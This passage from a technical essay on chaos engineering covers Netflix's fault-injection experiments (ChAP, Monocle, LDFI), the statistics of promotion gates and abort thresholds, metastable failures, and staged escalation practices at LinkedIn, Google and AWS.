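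"Covered" also has a limited meaning here. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that LDFI assumes a request that survived a set of faults once will always survive them, even though timing varies in real systems. Like Netflix's other small experiments, the trial also couldn't show whether a fallback would keep working in a full outage.

LDFI also lacks Monocle's ranking. *Feedback-based, Automated Failure Testing of Microservice-based Applications* (2019) criticises LDFI for treating every candidate combination as equally worth testing. Alvaro and colleagues had already hoped to rank combinations by likelihood, using records of how often hardware failed and which software had recently changed. When the podcast's host asked whether Monocle, Netflix's later automation, used LDFI, Tucker replied that the team was doing "something slightly different"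 and described starting from dependencies with fallbacks.

*FastFI* (2026) compares its approach with several descendants of LDFI, which start with single faults and then try progressively larger combinations. The solver can become the bottleneck. For one request in a test application, it couldn't find a solution within 10,000 seconds, nearly three hours, once the formula had grown to six clauses.

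### Faults that Netflix could not inject

Monocle and LDFI could choose only from the faults that FIT could inject. Alvaro and Tymon argue that a caller experiences any fault as an explicit error, a corrupted response or a delay. FIT could produce errors and delays, but it had no setting for corrupted responses. Alvaro and Tymon suspect that injecting delays alone would expose most bugs in fault handling, because ordinary unit tests can cover errors and corrupted responses. Monocle's engineers instead gave outright failure the greatest weight. Tucker's account of the well-tested service whose failure caused an outage supports their choice, though it is only one case.

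Adding new kinds of fault was also slow. A new version of FIT's shared Java code could take months to reach every service, and the growing number of services written in JavaScript needed their own libraries.

Even for explicit errors, FIT could cause only one type at each injection point, although a service can fail in several ways. Basiri and colleagues once ran an experiment in which calls to a particular service returned an error, and the system handled it gracefully. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in service discovery, the directory that callers use to find a server's address. The experiment had not tested what callers would do when there was no server to call.

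## Deciding whether a stage has been passed

Before engineers widen a fault or make it harsher, they have to decide whether the system withstood the last one. The *promotion gate* is the condition that must hold before the next stage begins. A gate can hold back a healthy system because of random variation, or pass a weak one because the experiment was too small to reveal the weakness. Passing a weak system is usually worse, because the next stage exposes more people to the same weakness.

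### One ChAP experiment from start to finish

Basiri and colleagues (2019) describe a bookmarks experiment in which an engineer tells Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) to make the API service's calls to bookmarks fail and to observe the API service. The hypothesis is that viewers can still start videos.

ChAP uses Spinnaker, Netflix's software-delivery system, to build the two-server clusters for the control and experiment groups. Spinnaker first copies the API service's current settings so that the new servers start with them. Each cluster has its own network name, which no other service calls yet, so the cluster receives no traffic. ChAP also starts a job that counts successful and failed video starts and downloads in both groups and reports the counts every second. Netflix's usual monitoring lags by about five minutes, which is too slow if the fault is hurting viewers.

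ChAP waits until then to announce the experiment to Zuul, the gateway that receives all requests from viewers' devices. A filter in Zuul picks 1% of users at random for each group and tags their requests. The tags direct control users' calls for the API service to the control cluster and experiment users' calls to the experiment cluster. The experiment tag also makes calls to bookmarks fail.

Users stay in their group for the whole run. In the 2021 talk *A Sticky Situation*, Tucker contrasts this with Netflix's ordinary *canary* tests, in which engineers try new code on a few servers before releasing it everywhere. In those tests, a retry after a failed request will probably reach a server without the new code. Keeping users in one group makes a problem easier to see but is worse for the users it affects.

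While the fault is active, engineers can compare the two groups' stream starts and errors, and the two clusters' response times, error rates and processor use. ChAP ends the run early if it detects excessive harm. Otherwise, when the time is up, it withdraws the announcement, so Zuul stops rerouting requests and injecting the fault. ChAP then deletes both clusters and has Kayenta, Netflix's canary-analysis program, check the recorded metrics for statistically significant differences.

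### Why the control group runs at the same time

Comparing stream starts before and during a fault, without a control group, can be misleading because stream starts change anyway. If they are rising by 2% every half hour as evening approaches, a fault that stops 1% of them will still leave the figure higher half an hour later. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide to testing new software versions on part of the live traffic, calls time one of the biggest sources of change in such metrics. Comparing today with the same hour last week removes the daily rhythm, but not the effect of a public holiday, a popular new series or another team's release. All of these affect both of ChAP's groups at the same time, and because ChAP assigns users at random, any differences between the groups apart from the fault's effect are due to chance.

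Comparing the experiment group with a control group can't reveal harm that reaches both equally. At Netflix, the two groups share most other services, so if retries from the experiment group slowed one of those services, viewers in both groups would suffer and the difference between them could stay near zero. Google therefore recommends also checking absolute targets, such as the share of all requests that succeed.

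At the last stage, when every user receives the fault, no control group remains. Engineers have to go back to comparing stream starts with last week's curve, at the stage where a mistake would do the most harm. Evacuating a whole region creates the same difficulty because it also changes the load on the regions that receive its traffic.

### How many users a pass needs

The calculations below are illustrations and don't use Netflix's data. Suppose 99.5% of users who press play succeed, and engineers want to know if a fault lowers this to 99.0%. The drop looks small, but it doubles the number of people who can't watch. The engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the fault does nothing, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. Statisticians call that second figure the test's *power*. A standard approximation for the number of users needed in each group is:

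n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

Here p<sub>1</sub> is 0.995 and p<sub>2</sub> is 0.990. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The result is about 4,700 users per group. With only 1,000 per group, the test would miss the fall about three-quarters of the time. To detect a fall one-fifth as large, to 99.4%, engineers would need about 86,000 users per group.

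Netflix can put 4,700 people in each of the two groups without using much of its audience. A service with 20,000 active users would need almost half of them, so it couldn't learn much from a small first stage. Tucker advises against sticky experiments on services with little traffic, because users would stay in the faulty group while nobody could tell whether to stop the experiment.

The formula counts each user once. Counting every error instead can exaggerate the evidence, because one device may report the same failure many times. In one experiment Tucker describes, devices reported about four errors for every lost stream start because each device retried. Basiri and colleagues found that a single error-prone device, placed in one group by chance, could create a false signal.

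A longer run may also help more than a larger group. If a metric arrives once a minute, a 30-minute run gives 30 readings per group, and adding users makes each reading less noisy without adding more readings. Tucker says Netflix's ordinary canary tests took at least two hours to produce a decision from readings like these. ChAP gave a fairly solid signal in about 45 minutes, largely because it recorded customer metrics every second.

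Some of the remaining noise is predictable, since a device that was slow to start videos yesterday will probably be slow today. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) adjusted the results of a streaming canary test for measurements taken before the test began, which shortened the time needed to reach a decision.

### Failures that an average hides

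An experiment with enough users overall may still have too few of the users a fault affects. Suppose each group has 10,000 users, and ten of them own a particular brand of television. If the fault stops all ten in the experiment group from watching, the group's success rate falls from 99.5% to about 99.4%. The *standard error* of the difference between the groups, which measures how much that difference varies by chance, is also about 0.1 percentage points. A test at the 5% level would detect a shift of one standard error only about one time in six.

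The failure would be obvious if engineers looked at that television separately. If the fault made no difference, ten failures among those 20 owners would all fall in one group only about once in 90,000 times. But Netflix runs on thousands of types of device, and if engineers checked 1,000 of them at the 5% level, they could expect up to 50 false alarms. A much stricter limit of 0.005% for each device would prevent most of those and still detect the failure on that television. However, it would miss a fault that stopped only half of the ten owners exposed to it. For a device with three owners in each group, even a fault that stopped all three owners exposed to it wouldn't meet the limit, because three failures among six people fall in one group by chance one time in ten.

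In Gremlin's podcast, Tucker says the team tries to run chaos experiments in different regions and at different times of day, partly because the mix of devices varies. This gives the team more chances to include rare devices without exposing a larger share of their owners at once.

### No difference detected, or a difference shown to be small

Suppose the engineers decide beforehand that they can tolerate a drop of up to 0.5 percentage points in the success rate. The table shows three hypothetical results, each with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true changes compatible with the data.

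| Users per group | Success rate, control and experiment | 95% interval for the change, in percentage points | Difference detected? | Shown to be within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.50% and 99.50% | −0.62 to +0.62 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 99.50% and 99.50% | −0.20 to +0.20 | No | Yes |
| 1,000,000 | 99.50% and 99.45% | −0.07 to −0.03 | Yes | Yes |

If a stage counts as passed whenever the test detects no difference, the easiest way to pass is to collect too little data. The experiment with 1,000 users would pass even though the fault may have more than doubled the number of failures, while the one with a million users would fail over a loss that is about a tenth of what the engineers can tolerate.

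A promotion gate should require evidence that the harm is within tolerance, so the lower end of the interval must be above −0.5 points. An experiment with too few users will then fail, as it should. If the fault has no effect, the experiment needs about 3,100 users per group for an 80% chance of passing, or about 78,000 if the tolerance is 0.1 points. A training program that makes faults harsher when an agent's success rate seems to have held up also needs evidence that any drop is within tolerance.

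Netflix has used a rule of this kind to test new versions of its apps. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), the developer chooses a tolerance for how much worse the new version may be, and the test updates its confidence limits as data arrive. It rejects the new version once the data show that it is worse, and accepts it once they show that any worsening is smaller than the tolerance. Until then, it keeps collecting data.

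The test compares whole distributions, for example the shares of viewers whose video starts within one second, two seconds and every other length of time. It measures the largest gap between the two groups' curves. For a single look at the data, the paper gives the number of observations per group as

n = 2 ln(4/α) / r<sup>2</sup>

where α is the accepted chance of error and r is at most half the tolerance. With α at 5% and a tolerance of five percentage points, n is about 14,000. With a tolerance of one point, it is about 350,000. These numbers are large because the guarantee covers every point on the curve at once.

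Most standard tests assume that somebody looks at the result once, at the end. The paper reports that Netflix developers often ran such tests repeatedly to find problems sooner. In the paper's simulation of 100 comparisons between identical groups, each tested after every new pair of observations, two standard tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, while the sequential test raised none. The sequential test can also detect large harms quickly. It took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped playback on several devices, whereas Netflix's existing method would have needed 30 minutes or more. Confirming a pass takes longer, because ruling out a small loss requires far more data than detecting a large one.

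Repeating a failed experiment until it passes would undermine any of these rules. If each run has an 80% chance of catching a real weakness, a faulty system has about an even chance of passing at least one of three runs. Monocle guards against this by requiring a person to look at a failed experiment before it runs again.

### What Kayenta counts as a pass

Kayenta's standard judge tests for a detectable difference between the groups. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, it estimates the typical difference for each metric and puts a 98% confidence interval around it. It flags the metric only if the whole interval lies outside a band around zero and the change also exceeds a limit the user has set. The band extends a quarter of the estimated difference to each side of zero, so if response times seem to have risen by 20 milliseconds, the whole interval must lie above 5 milliseconds.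 Because the band grows with the estimate, it doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm that somebody has judged acceptable.

Every other metric with enough data passes. In an example from Spinnaker, response times rise by 23%, more than the 20% the user allowed, but the metric still passes because the data are noisy. Such a pass might be acceptable for a routine software release, but it is weak evidence that it is safe to expose more users to a fault.

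Kayenta then calculates the percentage of metrics that passed in each category and takes a weighted average of the categories. If nine of ten equally weighted metrics pass, the score is 90. Users choose the score needed to pass and can set a lower one that counts as marginal. Allowing a few flagged metrics makes sense because a dozen independent metrics, each with a 2% chance of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm in about 22% of runs. Users can also mark a metric as critical, so that a large enough change in the wrong direction reduces the whole score to zero.

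By default, Kayenta leaves a metric without data out of the score, and a category with no data counts as 100. Missing data makes the whole test fail only when at least half of all metrics are affected. A fault that breaks error reporting could therefore improve the score, unless engineers have configured Kayenta to require data for the error metric.

Google Cloud's *Introducing Kayenta* explains that the score can determine whether a new version is released automatically, rejected or sent to a person for approval. Netflix's accounts of ChAP describe Kayenta only as a way to analyse an experiment.

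### Who decides to go further

The O'Reilly book tells engineers to define what counts as "ok" before the experiment, including the range of values they will tolerate. It says they can widen the scope "once you've gained some confidence" from smaller experiments, but not how many passes, users or hours that takes. Netflix's papers and talks about ChAP give no numerical rule either. An early paper on ChAP by Basiri and colleagues describes an engineer comparing graphs from the two groups and judging whether the system had coped. Kayenta later took over much of the comparison, but engineers still used their judgement to decide when to widen a fault.

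ChAP's users didn't often decide whether a stage had been passed. When the host of Gremlin's podcast asked whether a clean result led to a larger blast radius, Tucker replied that the team didn't typically add customers, though it might run the experiment for longer. If customers were unharmed at the end of the run, ChAP also checked whether the servers had come close to their limits, so that a service's owners could add capacity. This check matters for escalation because a server that is near its limit at 1% may not have capacity for the extra work at 10%.

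Google suggests changing the gate from stage to stage. The first stage is small and checks only for the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages include more people and can use subtler metrics. This fits the sample-size calculations, since a test on 1,000 people can rule out a disaster but not a slight loss. Google also warns that performance problems usually appear only under heavy load, so a pass at a quiet hour is weak evidence that the system will cope with the evening peak.

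ChAP does control an automatic gate in a newer system that checks data instead of injecting faults. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes how Netflix tests each new version of its catalogue data, which record what titles exist and where they are available. ChAP sends some viewers to servers with the new version and others to servers with the current one. If stream starts get worse with the new version, the system blocks publication. The team had about ten minutes for each check, but its existing analysis tools needed 30 to 60 minutes to reach statistical confidence, so it tuned the thresholds to give a faster, less certain result. Amados doesn't publish the thresholds.

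The team also tested the gate by deliberately corrupting catalogue data and sending about 0.2% of global traffic through the check. The gate detected the problems within two and a half to four minutes, with ten times as many errors in the experiment group as in the control group. Chaos engineers could test a promotion gate the same way, by giving it a failure it should catch. However, Amados and colleagues made high-profile titles unavailable, so their results provide little evidence about whether the gate would detect damage to a film that few people watch.

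### Why a pass expires

Even a well-measured pass describes the system only as it was during the experiment. The O'Reilly book points out that engineers can't know in advance which change will alter a result, so they have to assume that any change might. As an invented example, suppose they make 300 changes a day and one change in 10,000 breaks the bookmarks fallback. The chance that the fallback has broken is about 19% a week after a pass and about 59% after 30 days. At rates like these, a month-old pass would be poor support for a wider experiment.

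The book's ideal is to repeat the experiments with every change, but Netflix has repeated them on a schedule. Monocle runs an experiment again after a set number of days, and Tucker says that some teams tested their dependencies every week or every other week as part of their release process. Region evacuations were monthly in 2016 and fortnightly by the time of the podcast, when every second one lasted overnight to test the effects of scale. The catalogue check repeats most often, about every ten minutes, because each pass applies to only one version of the data.

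When an escalation takes weeks, the result of an early stage may no longer hold by the time the next stage begins. If engineers tested a fault on 1% of users in March and want to try 10% in April, they should first repeat the 1% experiment. This exposes a small group to the fault for another half hour or so, but it can reveal a fallback that has broken since March before ten times as many people depend on it.

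## Abort conditions and limits on exposure

A promotion gate works between stages, so engineers need other ways to protect users while a fault is active. They limit in advance how many users the fault can reach, stop the experiment if it does too much harm, and prepare a way to restore the service in case stopping isn't enough. An *abort condition* is a limit, set before the experiment, that ends the fault injection immediately if breached.

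### Limits set before the fault begins

Basiri and colleagues describe three limits on every ChAP experiment in 2019. One was that experiments ran only on weekdays between 9 am and 5 pm, so that engineers would probably be at work if something went wrong. Jones adds in the LaunchDarkly talk that the team didn't want to wake anybody up. The drawback is that an experiment during viewers' working hours misses their evening peak, when servers have the least capacity to spare.

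Netflix limited all the experiments running at one time to a combined 5% of the traffic in each of its three regions. A limit on each experiment alone wouldn't be enough, because ten teams could each test a fault on 1% of users and together expose 10%. Two of those faults might also put extra load on the same shared service. The cap doesn't limit how far the harm from a fault can spread beyond the traffic in the experiments.

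ChAP also ran no experiments during a *failover*, when engineers move viewers out of a troubled region. ChAP sizes its small clusters for the expected traffic, and a failover makes that estimate wrong. With 50% more viewers in each remaining region, a small cluster's two servers might fail from the extra load alone. An experiment that went wrong during a failover could also damage the regions that had just received the extra viewers.

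### What a late stop costs

At first, Netflix relied on people to stop experiments. Jones recalls that the team would start one, hope it went well and watch the graphs from a "war room". The O'Reilly book recommends a "big red button" that ends an experiment immediately; Netflix's is on a screen. For experiments that run continuously, the book also recommends an automatic stop.

ChAP's automatic stop relied on a data stream that reported video starts every second, because Netflix's ordinary telemetry lagged by about five minutes. If the stream showed excessive harm, ChAP ended the experiment and sent the affected users back to the normal servers.

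The value of a quick stop is easy to estimate:

lost starts = starts per second × share of users exposed × share of their starts that fail × seconds until the fault ends

Suppose viewers normally start 1,000 videos per second and the fault stops everyone exposed to it from watching.

| Users exposed | Stopped after 10 seconds | Stopped after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 lost starts | 3,000 lost starts |
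| 100% | 10,000 lost starts | 300,000 lost starts |

Here, a small scope protects viewers better than a fast stop, because a fault that runs for five minutes on 1% of traffic disrupts less viewing than one that runs for 10 seconds on all of it. Ten seconds is also optimistic, since the automatic stop takes under five minutes according to Hochstein's 2018 slides. That delay includes waiting for data to arrive, collecting enough evidence, and switching the fault off.

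A mild fault takes longer to detect. Suppose each group normally produces ten starts a second, arriving at random, and ChAP stops the experiment when the gap between the groups reaches three standard errors. A fault that blocks half the starts would typically reach that limit in about five seconds, after 27 lost starts. A fault that blocks 5% would take about 12 minutes, with about 350 lost starts. An automatic stop therefore protects much better against a severe fault than against a small, steady loss. For the same reason, an experiment that runs to the end without an abort may not have passed the promotion gate.

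### Choosing the threshold

According to the O'Reilly book, an experiment may degrade a service enough to mildly annoy customers, but it should stop immediately when they can no longer use the service. The book's example of a firm threshold is 5% or more of requests failing to return a response to users' devices.

Engineers have to decide which requests an abort condition counts. If an experiment covers 1% of users and all their requests fail, the failure rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point. A 5% limit on all requests would therefore stop the experiment only after the damage had spread to other users. The same limit applied only to the experiment group would stop it almost immediately. Using both limits helps catch harm within the group as well as harm that spreads beyond it.

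Error counts were too noisy to work well as a trigger for the automatic stop. A single faulty device can inflate them, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the thresholds substantially. Suppose, for example, that a group normally produces 20 errors a minute and ChAP stops the experiment at 40. A single television that retries every two seconds adds 30 errors a minute and ends a harmless experiment. A threshold of 100 would prevent this, but it would also let an experiment run to the end when the fault had quadrupled errors to 80.

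*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same conflict in the checks Meta runs while releasing new software. KL and colleagues consider false alarms the main burden of operating these checks, since engineers stop investigating a check that often misfires. A check that is too loose to ever fire is also useless. Meta lets engineers test a proposed threshold on 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see how many real problems it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised. Over a year, this and other improvements cut the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. The paper doesn't give a matching figure for missed problems, so some of the reduction could have come from making the checks less sensitive.

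Another way to avoid reacting to a brief spike is to wait for several bad readings in a row. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors at Meta that do this. These experiments replay recorded requests through new code, and some of that code's calls go to live services. A monitor skips the first part of the run, then checks at regular intervals, and a good reading resets the count of bad ones. If a check gives a false alarm 5% of the time and runs once a minute for an hour, stopping at the first bad reading will end about 95% of harmless experiments. Requiring two bad readings in a row reduces that to about 13%, provided the readings are independent.

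The extra readings take time. Monitors of a shared service's general health stopped experiments a median of 62 seconds after the first bad reading, while monitors that traced errors to a particular experiment took a median of 121 seconds. Nadgowda and colleagues started the clock when a monitor first detected a problem, so these times leave out the harm that came before.

The faster monitors could detect that a shared service was crashing, but not whether the experiment they stopped had caused it, so one disturbance could end several experiments at once.

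### Why checking every second causes false alarms

An abort threshold that works well for a single check can work poorly when the check runs every second. Even when a fault has no effect, the measured difference between the two groups fluctuates around zero as data arrive. A standard test at the 5% level, run once, has a 5% chance of finding that difference outside its limits. With repeated checks, the chance of a false abort is higher, because the experiment stops the first time the difference crosses a limit, even if it would have returned to normal a minute later.

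For normally distributed data, ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%, a hundred to about 37%, and a thousand to about 53%. A program that checks every second will make a thousand checks in less than 17 minutes. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that a false alarm becomes certain if the checks continue forever.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) uses simulated surveys with no real effect to demonstrate the problem. It tested the results after every tenth respondent, from 100 to 2,500. Conventional tests produced false alarms far more often than the intended 5%, while a *sequential test*, designed for repeated checks, stayed below 5%.

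After each observation, the sequential test that Johari and colleagues recommend divides the probability of the data so far if there is an effect, averaged over a range of possible effects, by the probability of the same data if there is none. The test reports a difference when the resulting ratio reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, so the limit is 20 for a 5% chance.

When the fault has no effect, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. Such gamblers still have £1 on average whenever they stop, so at most one in 20 can stop at £20, because a larger share would push the average above £1.

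This protection requires more data. The method in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* puts a margin of error around the measured distribution of waiting times. With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a test that allows only one look. To match the narrower margin, engineers would need about four times as many observations. The need for more data may not matter when the harm is large, as in the playback bug that Netflix detected in 11 seconds. In another Netflix release, the same method took about 65 seconds to detect a slowdown that raised the median wait by an estimated 11 to 255 milliseconds.

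Sequential tests assume that observations are independent, so they don't solve the problem of the malfunctioning television. ChAP's automatic stop in 2019 was simpler than any of these tests, and Basiri and colleagues call it cruder than Kayenta's analysis at the end of a run.

### The Data Canary's ten minutes

The Data Canary, Netflix's system for checking catalogue data, has about ten minutes to complete each check. Amados explains that Netflix built it after a manual repair corrupted a data feed and emptied the records of some titles. The existing checks on new software missed the corruption because no code had changed. The Data Canary monitors stream starts in real time and aborts as soon as it detects a regression, without waiting to analyse a complete run.

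The team tested deliberately corrupted data on about 0.2% of traffic, and detection took up to four minutes, depending on the type of device. At 1,000 starts per second, at most 480 would fail in that time, compared with 240,000 if the same data had reached everyone and stopped them all from watching.

A sensitive threshold makes more sense here than in an ordinary fault experiment, because a false alarm leaves viewers with the previous version of the catalogue a little longer, while a missed problem sends damaged data to everyone. Amados doesn't report how often the system blocks good data or passes bad data, so it is unclear how much accuracy Netflix gave up for speed.

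The team also had to plan for restarts of the program that runs these checks. After a restart, the new copy has to find any experiment already in progress and take it over. Otherwise, the experiment could continue with no software checking its abort condition.

### Experiments that spread to other users

The O'Reilly book uses the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which began during a test of backup power for the coolant pumps, to introduce the danger of badly contained experiments. Some of the Netflix team's own experiments spread beyond their intended users, and the team believes that emergency stops prevented a much larger crisis. This belief is hard to judge because the book doesn't give the number of such experiments, the number of viewers affected or the time it took to stop the experiments.

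Nadgowda and colleagues describe similar accidents at Meta in more detail. In one, replayed requests triggered a hidden bug in a shared ranking service, and its servers repeatedly crashed and restarted. Monitoring soon revealed the crashes, but not which experiment was causing them. Engineers had to separate the experimental requests from ordinary ones before they could stop the right experiments.

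In the other accident, new code sent data in the wrong shape to a shared prediction service. A single bad request could disable a server until somebody restarted it. An automatic stop can't prevent this kind of failure, because the first request does the damage. If an experiment sends one bad request to each of 100 servers, it can disable all of them, even though those requests are a tiny share of the traffic.

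For such faults, the number of servers they can reach matters more than the percentage of traffic. Meta therefore sends some experimental requests to one group of servers and others to a separate copy of the service. Over 90 days, servers in the separate copies of the ranking service crashed more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the servers that handled users' requests, although many crashes were repeats of the same failure. ChAP's small clusters offer similar protection, but only for the service under observation.

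### When removing the fault doesn't restore the service

The calculation of lost starts assumes that viewers can watch again as soon as the fault ends, but sometimes they can't. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines a *metastable failure* as one in which the effects of a temporary failure persist after the original problem has gone.

Slides from a USENIX computing conference give the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program reduces its capacity to 600, and callers begin to retry, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load stays at 1,400 because requests keep timing out and callers keep retrying.

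Whether a system gets stuck can depend on how long the disturbance lasts. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Callers retry every four steps until they get an answer. Once the queue is longer than about 140 requests, a new request waits more than four steps, so its caller sends it at least twice. The server then receives about 60 requests per step, and the queue grows.

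If demand on this server jumps to 70 requests per step for two steps, a queue of 70 builds up, and the server clears it after demand returns to normal. If the surge lasts five steps, the queue reaches 175 and keeps growing even after demand falls back to 30. A prompt abort can therefore prevent far more losses than those of the extra seconds, because it may end the fault before the overload becomes self-sustaining.

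Slides from another USENIX talk describe this problem at one company, where many requests kept failing after engineers ended a planned disaster-recovery test. Machines kept recovering and failing again. When a region came back, a rush of traffic overwhelmed it. The engineers restarted machines, but some ran out of memory and crashed. They also tried tighter limits on the number of requests.

Amazon's outage of October 2025 was an accident, but it too lasted much longer than the initial fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the company's DynamoDB database had higher error rates than usual for just under three hours, until 2:40 am, but the wider disruption continued until 2:20 pm. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems with EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, got worse after DynamoDB recovered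 and lasted about 12 more hours.

Such failures are uncommon but can be severe. According to the USENIX slides with the retry example, a search of more than 600 public incident reports found 21 metastable failures, and four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable failures. In the earlier illustration, a five-minute fault on 1% of users caused 3,000 starts to fail. If that fault left the whole service overloaded for two hours and half of all starts failed, another 3.6 million would be lost.

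Farahbakhsh and colleagues note that engineers have often had to take drastic measures to end these failures, such as restarting the system or cutting off communication between its parts. Prevention can be simpler. In their example, the failure disappears if callers wait longer after each unsuccessful retry. Serving original requests before retries can also prevent it, without the added delay.

ChAP deletes its small clusters when the fault ends. This removes any servers that are still in trouble, but it also prevents engineers from learning whether those servers would have recovered by themselves. Engineers could keep the clusters running for a few more minutes and require response times to return to normal as part of the promotion gate. That still wouldn't show whether a shared service would recover from a fault that affected everyone. Before exposing all traffic, engineers therefore need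 a tested way to reject excess requests quickly.

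## Staged escalation outside Netflix and the evidence for it

Other companies also begin with faults that can affect only a few people, but they don't all follow Netflix's route from a test device to all traffic. At LinkedIn, an engineer can break a page for one person at a time. Google holds a yearly company-wide exercise called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), whose simulated disasters have grown from the failure of one service to the loss of a data centre. Amazon Web Services advises customers to increase the share of affected resources in steps.

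| | LinkedIn's page tests | Google's DiRT | AWS's advice to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of scope | One member or one request | A service, a shared system, then a data centre | 1% of resources, then for example 5%, 10% and 25% |
| Promotion gate | No rule given | Engineers repair what the last disaster exposed | "Validation results", with no number |
| Abort condition | No numerical limit given | Staff revert a test that goes wrong | An alarm, for example at 0.1% errors |
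| Who decides | The engineer running the test | A technical team reviews every test | The infrastructure team approves production tests |

### LinkedIn breaks one person's page

LinkedIn runs about 10,000 small services. As Strzalkowski explains in *Request Disruption at LinkedIn*, a page could fail completely because one service didn't answer, even when the page didn't need that service's data. LinkedIn's engineers built a tool called LinkedOut to find such cases. It works inside the library that most of the company's services use to call one another. Just before a request leaves the caller, LinkedOut can delay it, replace it with an error, or drop it so that the caller times out. An engineer can switch on the fault from a browser extension, and it affects only that engineer's page.

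Michael Kehoe, a LinkedIn reliability engineer, says on Gremlin's podcast that any software engineer can run these tests on their own LinkedIn account without help from his team. LinkedIn also repeats the tests when it releases new code, to check that the code hasn't made an optional service essential. When a test affects only the person who chose to run it, a numerical stop limit would add little protection.

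LinkedOut can also inject faults through LinkedIn's A/B testing system, which normally compares groups of members, but neither engineer describes rules for expanding a fault from one account to a group. Even a wider fault wouldn't show whether the service receiving the calls could survive a flood of retries, because LinkedOut avoids disturbing that service.

LinkedIn tests capacity separately. According to Kehoe (2018), artificial load on individual services did not give engineers enough confidence that one data centre could take over another's traffic, so they move live traffic between data centres every business day. LinkedIn has thus publicly described a very small stage and a very large one, but little in between.

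Another tool, FireDrill, slows the network or uses up processor time, and engineers can limit it to one running copy of a program. Other teams may be running programs on the same machine, so Kehoe expects whoever runs the test to warn those teams first.

### Google moves to a larger disaster after repairs

Google's reliability engineers founded DiRT in 2006, and O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* traces it to role-playing exercises. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes how DiRT grew from exercises in which each team tested its own service and the larger disaster was imaginary. These early tests had to be safe and cause no disruption. The organisers knew some were not very useful, but accepted this because easy tests got teams to take part.

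In a later exercise, the organisers took down the servers that stored Google's source code. This revealed that several critical functions had no backup elsewhere. While engineers were fixing this, the organisers simulated an earthquake that disabled a data centre near Google's headquarters. Some teams tried to keep their services running on their own workstations, but this failed because the organisers had also disconnected the headquarters, and most teams couldn't log in to their workstations anyway.

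Google escalated after a system had failed and engineers had repaired it, whereas Netflix usually widened a fault after the system had coped with it. A repair can reveal a limit that the original failure had hidden. In Google's first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, and the organisers discovered that the conference line could hold only 40 callers.

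A cross-functional technical team reviews every DiRT test, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. Staff in a command centre watch all the tests and step in if one goes wrong. A service can be exempt if its team already knows it would fail, but Google counts it as having failed. Teams can't skip a test by claiming that their service would pass. Even with these precautions, DiRT has caused accidental outages and, in some cases, a loss of revenue.

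A fault limited to a small percentage of a system can still cause a large outage. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test in which engineers blocked access to one database out of a hundred to look for hidden dependencies. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company lost access to important systems. The engineers stopped the test at once, but their attempt to restore the permissions failed because nobody had tried the rollback in a test environment. Restoring full access took about an hour. The engineers had reviewed the test thoroughly and believed its scope was small, but they had greatly underestimated the database's importance.

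### Amazon's steps from 1% to 25%

AWS's *Architecting AI-powered resilience framework on AWS* (2026) gives the most explicit escalation schedule of the three companies. An experiment begins with 1% of a customer's resources, such as servers, and might then expand to 5%, 10% and 25%. An alarm should stop the experiment well before the customer breaks its *service-level agreement*, a contract that sets the expected performance. If the agreement allows 1% of requests to fail, AWS suggests stopping the experiment when 0.1% fail.

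The rule for moving to the next step is less exact. AWS bases it on the customer's "risk tolerance and validation results", and tells customers to check that the 1% experiment finished without setting off the alarm. How much that proves depends on which errors the alarm counts. Suppose it counts errors across the whole application, requests are spread evenly over the servers, and there are no other errors.

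| Servers with the fault | Share of their requests that must fail to reach 0.1% overall |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.4% |

A fault that breaks 8% of requests on the affected servers would not trigger an alarm at the stage where 1% of servers are affected, because only 0.08% of all requests would fail. At 5% of servers, the same fault would cause 0.4% of all requests to fail, four times the limit. Customers therefore need to measure the affected servers separately to decide whether the stage has passed.

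The example schedule also ends before it reaches the size of some realistic failures. When 25% of servers stop working, each remaining server has to handle a third more traffic. If one of three equal zones failed, each remaining server would have to handle 50% more. A customer who stops at 25% therefore can't assume that the application would survive the loss of a zone.

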